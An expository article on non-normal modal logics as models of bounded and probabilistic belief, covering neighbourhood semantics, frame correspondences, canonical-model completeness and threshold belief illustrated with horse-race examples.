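# Non-Normal Modal Logics as Models of Bounded and Probabilistic Belief

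## What does standard modal logic assume about a believer?

Modal logic extends propositional logic with an operator, written □ and pronounced "box", that qualifies a sentence. Depending on the application, □φ can mean that φ is necessary, that φ ought to be the case, or that an agent knows or believes φ. Most modal logics in common use belong to a family called normal modal logics. Non-normal modal logics are weaker because they lack at least one of a handful of principles that every normal logic contains. These principles seem harmless when □ means necessity, but when it means belief, they imply that an agent believes everything that follows from their beliefs taken together. No human does this. An agent who believes whatever is probable enough doesn't either, even with unlimited time to think, because two probable claims can have an improbable conjunction.

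According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Georg Henrik von Wright began the formal study of the modal logic of belief in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* gave it the possible-worlds interpretation on which later work builds.

### Belief as truth at every accessible world

A possible world here is a complete specification of the features that matter in a given context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the example of someone who wonders who will be the next mayor of Vienna. She needs to tell the candidates apart but can ignore whether the winner is left-handed. A proposition is the set of worlds where it is true. If ‖φ‖ is the set of worlds where the sentence φ is true, then ‖φ∧ψ‖ (φ and ψ) is the intersection of ‖φ‖ and ‖ψ‖, ‖¬φ‖ (not φ) is the complement of ‖φ‖, and φ entails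 ψ when ‖φ‖ is a subset of ‖ψ‖. The sentences p and ¬¬p are true at the same worlds, so they express the same proposition. A theory that takes propositions as the objects of belief therefore cannot represent someone who believes p but not ¬¬p.

To represent what an agent believes, the standard semantics adds a relation R between worlds. If wRv, then v is accessible from w, meaning that what the agent believes at w leaves v open as a way things might be. A set of worlds with such a relation is a Kripke frame, after Saul Kripke; Kripke (1963), in *Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I*, treated the systems "called 'normal'" and promised a sequel on the others. The truth condition for the box is:

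□φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that wRv.

If R(w) is the set of worlds accessible from w, the condition becomes R(w) ⊆ ‖φ‖. Sergot (2007) uses this form alongside the first in *Classical systems*.

An example from the encyclopedia's entry on epistemic logic illustrates the clause. Zoe can hear a yard but cannot see it. The hen, if there is one, always clucks, and the dog, if there is one, never barks. There are four possible worlds, depending on whether there is a hen and whether there is a dog. Suppose that in fact there is a hen and no dog. Two worlds are accessible to Zoe, one with both animals and one with only the hen. The hen is present in both, so "□ hen" is true. The dog is present in only one, so Zoe has no view about whether there is a dog. The encyclopedia interprets the box as knowledge, which requires the actual world to be among the accessible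 ones. A model of belief drops that requirement. If the clucking comes from a recording and there is no hen, the actual world is outside R(w), the set of accessible worlds, and Zoe's belief that there is a hen is false.

Three principles follow from the truth condition in a line or so each.

- **Closure under conjunction**, □φ∧□ψ→□(φ∧ψ): if φ is true at every accessible world and so is ψ, then φ∧ψ is true at every accessible world.
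- **The distribution axiom**, □(φ→ψ)→(□φ→□ψ): if φ→ψ and φ are both true at every accessible world, then so is ψ, by ordinary logic applied at each world.
- **Necessitation**, the rule that every theorem is boxed: a theorem is true at every world, and therefore at every accessible one.

These arguments hold for any relation R, so the three principles differ from most others discussed in connection with belief. The principle □φ→□□φ, for instance, holds on a frame exactly when R is transitive, so a theorist who doubts that agents always believe that they have the beliefs they do can choose a non-transitive relation. No choice of relation removes the distribution axiom, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who uses Kripke models of any type has to accept it.

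The reason lies in R(w) itself. It is a set of worlds, hence a proposition, and it is the strongest proposition that the agent believes. Every other belief is a weaker proposition that it entails. In effect the agent has one belief, and reads all the others off it. (If R(w) is empty the agent believes everything, contradictions included, which is why most logics of belief require at least one accessible world.)

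### Four principles and the weakest normal logic

To weaken the logic in a controlled way it helps to break normality into parts. In the table ⊤ stands for an arbitrary tautology.

| Principle | Statement | What it means for a believer |
|---|---|---|
| E, replacement of equivalents | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, so are □φ and □ψ | Wording makes no difference to belief |
| M, monotonicity | If ψ follows logically from φ, then □ψ follows from □φ | The agent believes each consequence of each single belief |
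| C, closure under conjunction | □φ∧□ψ→□(φ∧ψ) | The agent puts separate beliefs together |
| N, necessitation | □⊤ | The agent believes the tautology |

Given E, the formula □⊤ yields the full rule of necessitation, since every theorem is equivalent to ⊤. Texts also differ in how they state M. Pacuit (2007), in *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic*, states it as the formula □(φ∧ψ)→(□φ∧□ψ) and shows that, given E, the formula and the rule are equivalent. The rule gives the formula because φ∧ψ entails both φ and ψ. Conversely, if φ entails ψ, then φ is equivalent to φ∧ψ, so □φ implies □(φ∧ψ) by E, and the formula then gives □ψ.

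A modal logic is normal if it contains all the tautologies and the distribution axiom, and its rules include modus ponens and necessitation. The weakest normal logic contains only what follows from these axioms and rules. (Textbooks call both this logic and the distribution axiom "K", a letter also used for certainty.) A short proof shows that adding E, M, C and N to propositional logic gives exactly the weakest normal logic.

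The four principles E, M, C and N are together equivalent to the distribution axiom plus necessitation. Given □(φ→ψ) and □φ, C yields □((φ→ψ)∧φ). Since (φ→ψ)∧φ entails ψ, M then yields □ψ, which proves distribution. Necessitation follows from N and E, as above. Conversely, if φ entails ψ, then φ→ψ is a theorem, so necessitation gives □(φ→ψ) and distribution gives □φ→□ψ, which is M. Applying M in both directions gives E, and applying necessitation to ⊤ gives N. Applying necessitation to the tautology φ→(ψ→(φ∧ψ)) and then distribution twice gives C.

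Pacuit states a lemma that E and the distribution axiom together yield M and C, but the lemma is true only if necessitation (N) is added. Take an agent who believes that it will rain, in every equivalent wording, and believes nothing else. This agent never believes both a conditional and its antecedent, so the distribution axiom holds vacuously. M still fails, because the agent does not believe that it will rain or snow.

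Logicians call a modal logic classical if it satisfies E, monotonic if it satisfies E and M, and normal if it satisfies all four. A non-normal logic lacks at least one of them. "Non-normal" also has an older use, referring to C. I. Lewis's weak systems, such as S2 and S3, which lack the full rule of necessitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Origins of Modal Logic*, Kripke modelled these systems in 1965 by adding "non-normal worlds" where every boxed formula is false.

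Every normal logic, read as a logic of belief, treats the agent as logically omniscient, meaning that the agent believes all logical truths and all logical consequences of its beliefs. Sergot shows this with a single rule equivalent to distribution plus necessitation: whenever A₁, …, Aₙ jointly entail A, the formula (□A₁∧…∧□Aₙ)→□A is a theorem, for any number n of premises, including zero. With no premises the rule is necessitation, and with one it is M. With two or more, the agent has to combine beliefs, which requires C.

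This does not describe real people. If arithmetic holds at every world, so does the prime factorisation of any three-hundred-digit number, and the agent believes it without doing any work. Even E, which requires the same attitude to equivalent sentences, is a strong assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy slightly overstates its strength in saying that it amounts to assuming logical omniscience, since an agent can satisfy E and believe φ∧ψ without believing φ. But φ entails ψ exactly when φ is equivalent to φ∧ψ, so an agent able to recognise every equivalence could also recognise every entailment.

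### Credence and the Lockean thesis

So far belief has been all or nothing. A credence is a degree of belief, represented as a probability between 0 and 1. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne 2014) gives the example of a race between three horses, where the agent puts their chances of winning at 3:2:1. There are three worlds, one for each winner, and the agent's credences in them are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

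Only a few rules of probability matter for what follows. The set of all worlds has credence 1. *Additivity* is the rule that if X and Y cannot both be true, P(X∪Y) = P(X) + P(Y). The credence that horse 1 or horse 3 wins is therefore 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. These two rules imply that P(¬X) = 1 − P(X). *Monotonicity* is the rule that if X entails Y, then P(X) ≤ P(Y), because Y contains every world in X and no world has negative credence. The credence in X given Y is P(X|Y) = P(X∩Y)/P(Y), provided P(Y) is above 0. *Conditioning* means adopting this as the new credence in X after learning Y and nothing else. If the agent learns that horse 3 will not win, the credence in horse 1 rises from 1/2 to (1/2)/(5/6) = 3/5.

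On one view of how belief relates to credence, believing something means being certain of it, or giving it credence 1. This view suits standard modal logic very well, because van Eijck and Renne show that K is normal when Kφ means that φ has credence 1. K satisfies C because if φ and ψ each have credence 1, their negations each have credence 0. The worlds where φ∧ψ is false then have no credence, so φ∧ψ also has credence 1.

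Certainty, though, is too strict an account of ordinary belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections that Roorda raised in 1995. A person can believe that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States and sensibly refuse to risk a million dollars on it to win one dollar, even though credence 1 would make that a good bet. Worse, conditioning never lowers a credence of 1. If P(X) = 1, then P(X|Y) = 1 for every Y with positive credence, so an agent who updated by conditioning could never abandon a belief in response to evidence.

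The natural alternative to requiring certainty is to set a lower threshold for belief. The Lockean thesis holds that it is rational to believe a proposition exactly when it is rational to have high enough credence in it. Richard Foley named it in 1993 after similar-sounding remarks in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. The thesis doesn't specify what counts as high enough, or whether the threshold is the same for every rational agent or varies with context.

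The matching operator is threshold belief. Bφ is true when the agent's credence in φ is strictly above a fixed number c, where c is at least 1/2. Philosophers often write "at least" the threshold instead of "above" it. The choice matters at c = 1/2, because an agent with credence 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails would believe both under "at least" and neither under "above". A logician can work out the logic of B while rejecting the Lockean thesis, because B is a defined operator and the thesis is a claim about rationality. Van Eijck and Renne invite sceptics to read their results as being only about high probability.

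### Two reasons to weaken the logic

Two claims can each be probable enough to believe even when their conjunction is not. In the horse race, an agent with a threshold of 1/2 believes only claims with credence above 1/2. The agent has credence 5/6 that horse 1 or horse 2 will win, and 2/3 that horse 1 or horse 3 will win, and so believes both. Together these imply that horse 1 will win, but the agent does not believe this because its credence is exactly 1/2. C therefore fails, although the agent has made no mistake in logic or arithmetic. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. Pacuit sets it at 2/3 and takes two independent claims, each with probability 3/4. Their conjunction has probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, which is below the threshold.

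There is a long dispute, centred on the lottery and preface paradoxes, about whether a rational agent ought to believe such conjunctions anyway. Either way, no Kripke frame can represent the agent in the horse race, because there is no strongest believed proposition to serve as R(w). A model of this agent instead needs a neighbourhood function, which lists the believed propositions for each world directly.

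The other reason is that real reasoners have limited time and memory, so they do not draw every consequence of what they believe. A student may be certain of some axioms and have no opinion about a theorem whose proof runs to forty pages. This casts doubt on E, M and N as much as on C, and philosophers have looked for ways to relax these principles since at least the 1960s.

A logic can address one of these worries without the other. C fails for threshold belief, which resolves the horse race example. But every tautology has credence 1, so a threshold believer believes every tautology and, by the monotonicity of probability, every consequence of each single belief. Such an agent believes the conclusion of the forty-page proof, provided it believes the conjunction of the axioms. Conversely, a clerk might keep a file of sentences, add the conjunction of any two sentences already in it, and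 perform no other inference. C holds for the clerk, while E, M and N can all fail. A logic fitted to the clerk would capture a limit on inference but not uncertain evidence.

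## What replaces the Kripke frame when those assumptions are dropped?

Neighbourhood semantics replaces the accessible worlds with a list of the propositions an agent believes at each world, so it can represent the agent in the horse race.

A neighbourhood function ν assigns to each world w a collection ν(w) of sets of worlds, called the neighbourhoods of w. (Most texts write N for this function. The letter ν avoids a clash with the principle N.) A set W of worlds with such a function is a neighbourhood frame. A model adds a valuation, which fixes the worlds where each atomic sentence is true. "Not" and "and" work at each world exactly as before, and the box has a new clause:

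□φ is true at w if and only if ‖φ‖ ∈ ν(w).

Since a proposition is a set of worlds, ν(w) is the list of propositions that the agent believes at w. The definition puts no restriction on the list, which can be empty, include the empty set (a contradiction), or include a proposition without its consequences. With three worlds there are 8 propositions and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible lists, of which only 8 come from a set of accessible worlds.

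Dana Scott and Richard Montague independently invented neighbourhood semantics around 1970. Pacuit finds the idea already implicit in McKinsey and Tarski's 1944 work on logic and topology, the field from which the word "neighbourhood" comes. Krister Segerberg's essay on classical modal logic set out the basic results in 1971, and Brian Chellas included them in his 1980 textbook *Modal Logic: An Introduction*. According to Pacuit, for more than fifteen years after Segerberg's essay, logicians studied these systems mainly for their mathematical interest because they seemed to have no applications.

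Games later supplied examples in which C fails although nobody is uncertain about anything. Suppose that Ann moves left or right and Bob then picks one of two outcomes. The sentence p is true at both outcomes on the left and one on the right, and q is true at both on the right and one on the left. If □φ means that Ann can force φ, then □p is true because she can go left, and □q is true because she can go right. But □(p∧q) is false, because whichever way she goes, Bob can pick an outcome where only one of p and q is true.

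### An example with three worlds

Take three worlds, 1, 2 and 3, and let the neighbourhoods of each world be all the sets with at least two members: {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}. An agent who gave the three worlds equal credence and believed whatever had credence above 1/2 would believe exactly the propositions in this list.

M holds, because adding worlds to a set with at least two members leaves it with at least two. N holds, because the set of all worlds has three members. C fails. If p is true only at worlds 1 and 2, and q is true only at worlds 1 and 3, then □p and □q are both true, but p∧q is true only at world 1, and {1} is not a neighbourhood.

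The distribution axiom also fails. In this case p is still true at worlds 1 and 2, but r is true only at world 1. Then p→r is false only at world 2, so it is true at worlds 1 and 3. The agent therefore believes both p and p→r but does not believe r.

The set {2,3} is the proposition that world 1 is not actual. So the agent believes of each world that it is not actual, while also believing that one of the three is. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but no world makes all of them true. A Kripke frame cannot represent these beliefs, because every accessible world would have to lie in {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} at once, and no world does. With no accessible worlds, the agent would believe every contradiction, but the agent in the example believes none.

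### Which principle goes with which condition?

A principle holds on a frame when every instance of it is true at every world under every valuation. The next table gives, for each principle, the condition a frame must satisfy for the principle to hold. Each condition must hold for every world w, "neighbourhood" means neighbourhood of w, and W∖X is the set of worlds outside X.

| Principle | Condition on the neighbourhoods of w |
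|---|---|
| M | If X is a neighbourhood and X ⊆ Y, then Y is a neighbourhood |
| C | If X and Y are neighbourhoods, so is X∩Y |
| N | W is a neighbourhood |
| Distribution axiom | If X and (W∖X)∪Y are neighbourhoods, so is Y |
| ¬□⊥ (no belief in a contradiction ⊥) | The empty set is not a neighbourhood |
| D, □φ→¬□¬φ | If X is a neighbourhood, W∖X is not |
| T, □φ→φ | Every neighbourhood contains w |
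| 4, □φ→□□φ | If X ∈ ν(w), then {v : X ∈ ν(v)} ∈ ν(w) |
| 5, ¬□φ→□¬□φ | If X ∉ ν(w), then {v : X ∉ ν(v)} ∈ ν(w) |

Pacuit proves most of these correspondences and leaves the one for 5 as an exercise. Negri tabulates the ones for M, C and N in *Non-normal modal logics*, and Kogure (2025) states the ones for C, D and ¬□⊥ in *Provability interpretation of non-normal modal logics having neighborhood semantics*.

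The proofs all follow the same pattern, illustrated here with M. Suppose first that every superset of a neighbourhood is a neighbourhood. If φ entails ψ, then ‖φ‖ ⊆ ‖ψ‖, so whenever ‖φ‖ is a neighbourhood, ‖ψ‖ is one too. Conversely, suppose the condition fails, so that some neighbourhood X of w is included in a set Y that is not a neighbourhood of w. Choose a valuation that makes p true exactly at the worlds in X and q true exactly at those in Y. Then p∧q is also true exactly at the worlds in X, so □(p∧q) is true at w and □q is false there. This direction requires considering every valuation, because under a single valuation Y might be a proposition that no sentence expresses, and then no sentence would reveal the failure.

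The condition for 5 looks complicated because the principle has one box inside another. The sentence ¬□φ is true at exactly those worlds v where ‖φ‖ is not a neighbourhood of v. The agent at w believes ¬□φ if that set of worlds is a neighbourhood of w. Replacing ‖φ‖ with X gives the condition in the table. In the three-world example all worlds have the same neighbourhoods, so if X is not a neighbourhood of one world, it is not a neighbourhood of any, and the set is W. Since W is a neighbourhood of every world, 5 holds, and 4 holds for the same reason. An agent can therefore violate C and still always be right about what its own beliefs are.

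The table distinguishes D from ¬□⊥, although they are equivalent on a Kripke frame. Each holds there exactly when every world has at least one accessible world. On a neighbourhood frame they can differ. Suppose there are two worlds, each with the neighbourhoods {1}, {2} and {1,2}, and p is true only at world 1. The agent then believes p and believes ¬p, but does not believe the contradiction p∧¬p, so D fails while M, N and ¬□⊥ hold. Kogure notes that the two principles are equivalent again given C and N. With C, believing both p and ¬p implies believing a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ implies D. N makes W a neighbourhood, so D implies that the empty set is not one.

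The conditions also show which principles are independent of each other. The three-world example satisfies M and N but neither C nor the distribution axiom. If the only neighbourhoods are {1} and the whole set {1,2,3}, then C and N hold, but the distribution axiom fails because {1,2} is missing. If they are {1} and {2}, both M and C fail, but the distribution axiom holds trivially because no conditional with a believed antecedent is itself believed. Pacuit quotes Segerberg's remark that C is in a sense more fundamental than the distribution axiom, even though textbooks usually build normal logics on the latter. The remark seems right for a study of belief, because C isolates the step of combining two beliefs, while the distribution axiom also involves drawing a consequence from them.

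### Why E survives

The table has no row for E because E holds for every choice of neighbourhoods. Logically equivalent sentences φ and ψ express the same proposition, which is either on the list or not, so □φ and □ψ are either both true or both false. It follows by induction on sentence length that replacing any part of a sentence, however deeply nested, with an equivalent part does not change where the sentence is true.

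Neighbourhood semantics therefore answers the worry about probable conjunctions but only partly answers the worry about limited reasoning. Because M can fail, it can represent the student with no opinion about a theorem that follows from the axioms, but not a student who believes a sentence and doubts a longer, logically equivalent one.

Modelling that student requires a semantics that is sensitive to wording. Fitting, Marek and Truszczyński devised one for the pure logic of necessitation, which adds to propositional logic only the rule that if A is a theorem, so is □A. Their models give each sentence its own accessibility relation, so □p and □¬¬p can differ in truth value. *Uniform Lyndon interpolation for the pure logic of necessitation* (2025) gives proof systems for several extensions of this logic, and no proof in these systems needs an intermediate lemma.

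### From Kripke frames to neighbourhoods and back

Every Kripke frame is a neighbourhood frame in disguise. Given a relation R, let the neighbourhoods of w be all the sets that include R(w), the set of accessible worlds:

ν(w) = {X : R(w) ⊆ X}.

Then ‖φ‖ is a neighbourhood of w exactly when R(w) ⊆ ‖φ‖, which is the Kripke condition for □φ. Every sentence therefore has the same truth value at each world in both frames. Zoe can hear the hen and has no view about the dog, so two of the four worlds are accessible to her. Four worlds allow sixteen propositions, and her neighbourhoods are the four that include both accessible worlds.

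Only some neighbourhood frames can be converted back into Kripke frames. The core of ν(w) is the intersection of all the neighbourhoods of w, and it contains the worlds compatible with everything the agent believes. If the neighbourhoods come from a relation R, their core is R(w), which is itself a neighbourhood. Conversely, if the core is a neighbourhood and M holds, we can recover the relation by defining R(w) as the core. Every neighbourhood includes the core by the definition of an intersection, and every set that includes the core is a neighbourhood by M, so the neighbourhoods are exactly the sets that include R(w). Pacuit calls such neighbourhood frames "augmented", and Negri refers to Chellas's textbook for the details of the correspondence.

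On a finite frame, M, C and N are enough to guarantee this. Since there are finitely many worlds, each world has finitely many neighbourhoods, X₁, …, Xₙ, and by N it has at least one. By C, the intersection of any two neighbourhoods is a neighbourhood, so after n−1 steps the intersection of all of them, which is the core, is also a neighbourhood. By M, the argument of the previous paragraph then applies. An agent with finitely many worlds who satisfies all four principles therefore has a strongest belief and an accessibility relation, even if the model was defined without one.

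The proof relies on finiteness when it intersects the neighbourhoods two at a time, and this step can fail on an infinite frame. Let the worlds be the points of the interval from 0 to 1, and suppose that a process picks one of them uniformly at random. Let the neighbourhoods of every world be the sets with probability 1. This gives the certainty operator K for an agent whose credences match the process. K is normal, so M, C and N all hold.

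But any single point has probability 0. For each point x, the agent is therefore certain that the process will not pick x, so the set of all points other than x is a neighbourhood. Every point is missing from one of these sets, so the core is empty. The empty set has probability 0, so it is not a neighbourhood. The agent therefore has no strongest belief, and no accessibility relation produces these neighbourhoods. C allows the agent to combine any finite number of certainties. In this example, the agent could even combine countably many without contradiction, since a contradiction requires uncountably many.

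Pacuit makes the same point with another frame, whose neighbourhoods are the sets of numbers between −1 and 1 that include some interval (−1/n, 1/n) around 0. The published proof mistakenly gives the core as empty. The core is {0}, because 0 lies in every such interval. The conclusion still holds, because {0} includes no such interval and so is not a neighbourhood.

The missing relation makes no difference to the weakest normal logic. Pacuit states that this logic is complete both for the frames that satisfy M, C and N and for the frames that come from a relation, meaning that its theorems are exactly the sentences that hold on all frames of either kind. No set of modal sentences can therefore single out the frames that come from a relation. Such sentences would hold on all of those frames, so they would be theorems and would also hold on the unit-interval frame. A sentence contains only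 finitely many boxes and conjunctions, so it cannot express the uncountable combination that prevents the unit-interval frame from coming from a relation.

Some stronger normal logics are complete for a class of neighbourhood frames but not for any class of Kripke frames. Dov Gabbay and Martin Gerson found examples in the mid-1970s. Pacuit also reports two logics of Gerson's that are not complete for any class of neighbourhood frames.

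A different translation turns every neighbourhood frame into a richer Kripke frame. Kracht and Wolter, and independently Gasquet and Herzig, added the sets of worlds to the frame as extra points and used three relations, which lead from a world to its neighbourhoods, from a set to its members and from a set to its non-members. The non-normal □φ can then be defined using three normal boxes, one for each relation, as "some neighbourhood has φ true at all its members and false at all its non-members".

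### Completeness and the choice it leaves open

The weakest classical logic has E as its only principle about the box. E holds on every neighbourhood frame, so all theorems of this logic do too. Completeness is the converse claim that every sentence which holds on all neighbourhood frames is a theorem. *From Non-normality to Paranormality* (Jain, 2026) takes the completeness result from Pacuit's 2017 textbook *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic*. Pacuit's earlier course notes sketch the proof, which constructs a single model, the canonical model, in which every non-theorem is false at some world.

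The worlds of the canonical model are sets of sentences. A set is consistent if the logic derives no contradiction from it, and maximally consistent if in addition it contains, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Let the worlds be all the maximally consistent sets Γ, and write |φ| for the set of those that contain φ. An atomic sentence is true at Γ if it belongs to Γ. The neighbourhoods have to satisfy one requirement:

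|φ| is a neighbourhood of Γ if and only if □φ belongs to Γ.

Different sentences can determine the same set of worlds, so we must check that the requirement never conflicts with itself. If |φ| = |ψ|, then φ↔ψ is a theorem, because otherwise some maximally consistent set would contain one sentence without the other. The proof needs E only here, to infer that □φ↔□ψ is also a theorem. Γ therefore contains both □φ and □ψ or neither.

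Induction on the length of φ shows that φ is true at Γ exactly when φ belongs to Γ, or in symbols ‖φ‖ = |φ|. The cases for "not" and "and" follow from maximal consistency. For the box, □φ is true at Γ if and only if ‖φ‖ is a neighbourhood of Γ. Since φ is shorter than □φ, we already have ‖φ‖ = |φ|, and by the requirement |φ| is a neighbourhood of Γ exactly when □φ belongs to Γ.

Completeness follows. If φ is not a theorem, then ¬φ is consistent, so by a standard lemma ¬φ belongs to some maximally consistent set Γ. Since ¬φ is true at Γ, φ is false there, and so φ fails on at least one neighbourhood frame.

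The requirement covers only sets of the form |φ|. There are countably many sentences but uncountably many sets of worlds, so most sets of worlds do not have this form, and the requirement does not determine whether they are neighbourhoods. Excluding all of these sets gives the smallest canonical model, and including them all gives the largest. For E alone any choice works, because the proof does not depend on them. The standard canonical model for Kripke frames allows no such choice, because the sentences in Γ and Δ determine whether Δ is accessible from Γ.

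Once M is added, the choice of canonical model matters, because the neighbourhoods must be closed under supersets and those in the smallest canonical model are not. If □p belongs to Γ, then |p| is a neighbourhood of Γ. But |p| has uncountably many supersets, and only countably many of them correspond to sentences, so the smallest model leaves most of them out. We can fix this by adding all the supersets, so that X is a neighbourhood of Γ if and only if X includes some |φ| with □φ in Γ.

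M ensures that this adds no set |ψ| for which □ψ is not in Γ. If |ψ| includes |φ| and □φ is in Γ, then φ→ψ is a theorem, so □φ→□ψ is a theorem by M, and □ψ is in Γ. The enlarged model therefore still meets the requirement, and the truth claim is proved as before. So E with M is complete for the frames on which every superset of a neighbourhood is a neighbourhood.

C and N take less work, because the smallest model suffices when either is added to E. For C, the intersection of |φ| and |ψ| is |φ∧ψ|, and □(φ∧ψ) is in Γ whenever □φ and □ψ are. For N, |⊤| is the set of all worlds. When M is also present, adding supersets preserves the conditions for C and N. The same construction thus covers all eight logics formed by adding any selection of M, C and N to E.

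For belief, the open choice means that a complete list of the sentences an agent believes need not determine which propositions the agent believes. The list determines whether the agent believes any proposition that some sentence expresses, but it leaves belief in other propositions open except where a principle such as M forces an answer.

### Proof systems and computer-checked proofs

The completeness proof shows that derivations exist but doesn't give a method for finding them. Negri converts the truth clause into rules of proof. The calculus works with labelled statements, such as "A is true at x", "x is in a" and "a is a neighbourhood of x". To prove □A at x, one looks for a neighbourhood a of x and proves that A is true at every world in a and that every world where A is true is in a. Each further principle adds a rule taken from its frame condition. For example, the rule for M lets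 one infer "b is a neighbourhood of x" from "a is a neighbourhood of x" and "a is a subset of b". With M, one can also omit the second proof, since ‖A‖ is a neighbourhood whenever it contains one.

The eight logics differ in which unlabelled proof systems they can have. A logic has interpolation if, whenever φ→ψ is a theorem, there is a sentence θ built only from vocabulary that φ and ψ share, such that φ→θ and θ→ψ are theorems. According to *Interpolation in Proof Theory* (2026), E alone has this property in a strong form, and so does E with M, with N, with M and N, or with M and C. Interpolation fails for the two logics that have C without M, which are E with C and E with C and N. They therefore have no proof system in the semi-analytic format, which covers many of the usual unlabelled calculi. The three-world agent has M and N without C, so this failure does not affect it.

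Finite frames provide another way to test a sentence. David Lewis proved in 1974 that a logic with finitely many axioms, none of which puts a box inside a box, is complete for its finite neighbourhood frames. The axioms M, C, N and D all meet this condition. Kogure concludes from this that, for several such logics, a mechanical procedure decides which sentences are theorems. Lewis's theorem does not apply to the principle 4, which puts a box inside a box, but Kopnev gave a separate argument for several logics with 4 in 2023.

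In October 2025 the Formalized Formal Logic project checked Kopnev's result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. *Monthly Report 2025/10* (Palalansoukî and SnO2WMaN, 2025) describes the work, which covers E with 4 and several extensions by M, C, N and T. Palalansoukî and SnO2WMaN found a case missing from Kopnev's proof, and the main argument still held after they added it.

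Most computer-checked modal logic still starts from accessibility relations. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (Girlando and Montesi, 2026) presents a general Lean library that covers fifteen standard normal logics and many additional operators. The library interprets each operator by a relation between worlds, so every one-place box in it satisfies the distribution axiom.

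## Which modal principles fail when belief means high probability?

A neighbourhood function can violate M, C and N in any combination. But if the neighbourhoods of a world are the propositions with credence above a threshold c, some principles hold whatever the credences are, and others have counterexamples for every c below 1.

Logicians first studied this kind of belief as the logic of "probably". Hamblin's *The Modal "Probably"* (1959) introduced a one-place operator for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), "probably φ" in such a logic can mean that φ has probability at least t, for some t above 1/2, or that φ is plausible in a sense that need not involve numbers. Burgess developed the numerical version in 1969. Both added operators such as necessity or knowledge and studied how these interact with "probably".

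In 2003 Herzig used an operator for "more probable than its negation" in a logic of belief and action. Since P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), this is threshold belief with c = 1/2. Herzig and Longin noted in *On modal probability and belief* that such an operator is non-normal because it violates the principle C. In *Update, Probability, Knowledge and Belief*, van Eijck and Renne describe their system as an extension of Burgess's. They pair B with a knowledge operator, whereas Herzig paired his probability operator with a normal operator for beliefs that can be false.

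### Conjunction, distribution and truth

The three-world example that violated C has the same structure as van Eijck and Renne's race between three horses that are equally likely to win, with a threshold of 1/2. The agent believes of each horse that it will lose, with credence 2/3. It doesn't believe that horses 1 and 2 will both lose, which has credence 1/3, and it believes that one of them will win.

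Van Eijck and Renne defend this pattern by treating belief as willingness to bet. Suppose a ticket costs a dollars and pays b dollars if φ is true. The expected profit is b·P(φ) − a, which is positive exactly when P(φ) is above a/b. An agent with threshold c = a/b therefore expects to gain from a ticket on φ exactly when it believes φ. At c = 1/2, a one-dollar ticket pays two dollars. A ticket on horse 1 losing and a ticket on horse 2 losing each have an expected profit of 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of a dollar, but a ticket on both losing has an expected loss of 1/3 of a dollar. It is reasonable to buy the two separate tickets and refuse the joint one, because if horse 1 wins, the ticket on horse 2 losing still pays and the joint ticket does not.

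The equal-chances race refutes C only for thresholds below 2/3, but van Eijck and Renne adjust the chances so that one model refutes the distribution axiom at any threshold. Let horse 2 win with credence c, and horses 1 and 3 with credence (1−c)/2 each. Then:

- "Horse 1 loses" has credence c + (1−c)/2 = (1+c)/2.
- "If horse 1 loses, horse 2 wins" is false only if horse 3 wins, so it also has credence (1+c)/2.
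- "Horse 2 wins" has credence c.

When c is below 1, (1+c)/2 is above c, so the agent believes the conditional and its antecedent. It does not believe the consequent, because the consequent's credence is exactly c and belief requires credence above c. For instance, if c = 0.9, the horses' chances are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The conditional and its antecedent then each have credence 0.95, and the consequent has credence 0.9. The conjunction of the conditional and its antecedent is equivalent to "horse 2 wins", so C fails in this example too.

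The inference fails whether belief is defined as credence above the threshold or as credence of at least the threshold. The conclusion in the example only just misses the threshold, but with chances of 0.06, 0.88 and 0.06, the premises each have credence 0.94 and the conclusion has 0.88, which is below c = 0.9.

The same model refutes T, the principle Bφ→φ, because the agent believes that horse 1 will lose even at the world where horse 1 wins.

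### What the probability rules guarantee

M and N hold at every threshold below 1, because a claim's consequences are at least as probable as the claim and every tautology has credence 1. The agent never believes a contradiction, which has credence 0.

The consistency principle D, Bφ→¬B¬φ, holds exactly when the threshold c is at least 1/2. In that case, if P(φ) is above c, then P(¬φ) is below 1 − c, which is at most c. With c = 0.4, an agent about to toss a fair coin believes that the coin will land heads and believes that it will land tails, but does not believe the contradiction that it will do both. A threshold below 1/2 also forces the agent to believe φ or believe ¬φ for every φ, because P(φ) and P(¬φ) sum to 1 and so at least one of them is above c. Van Eijck and Renne set low thresholds aside for reasons of this kind.

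D and M together imply that any two beliefs are compatible. If φ and ψ could not both be true, φ would entail ¬ψ. An agent who believed φ would then believe ¬ψ by M, and so could not believe ψ by D. The textbook chapter *Logical (Conditional) Probability* axiomatises "probably" with N, D and M alone. (Its version of M has to be about entailment. If it were about conditionals that merely happen to be true, a false φ could never be probable, because φ→¬φ would be true and would make ¬φ probable as well.)

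Although C fails, a belief can always be combined with a certainty:

Kφ∧Bψ→B(φ∧ψ).

If φ has credence 1 and the agent believes ψ, then P(φ∧ψ) equals P(ψ), which is above c, because the worlds where φ is false have credence 0. A restricted form of the distribution axiom follows. If the agent is certain of φ→ψ and believes φ, then it believes their conjunction and, by M, believes ψ. The same argument works if the agent is certain of φ and merely believes φ→ψ. In the horse race, the agent is certain that exactly one horse will win, so if it believes that horse 1 will lose, it also believes that horse 2 or horse 3 will win.

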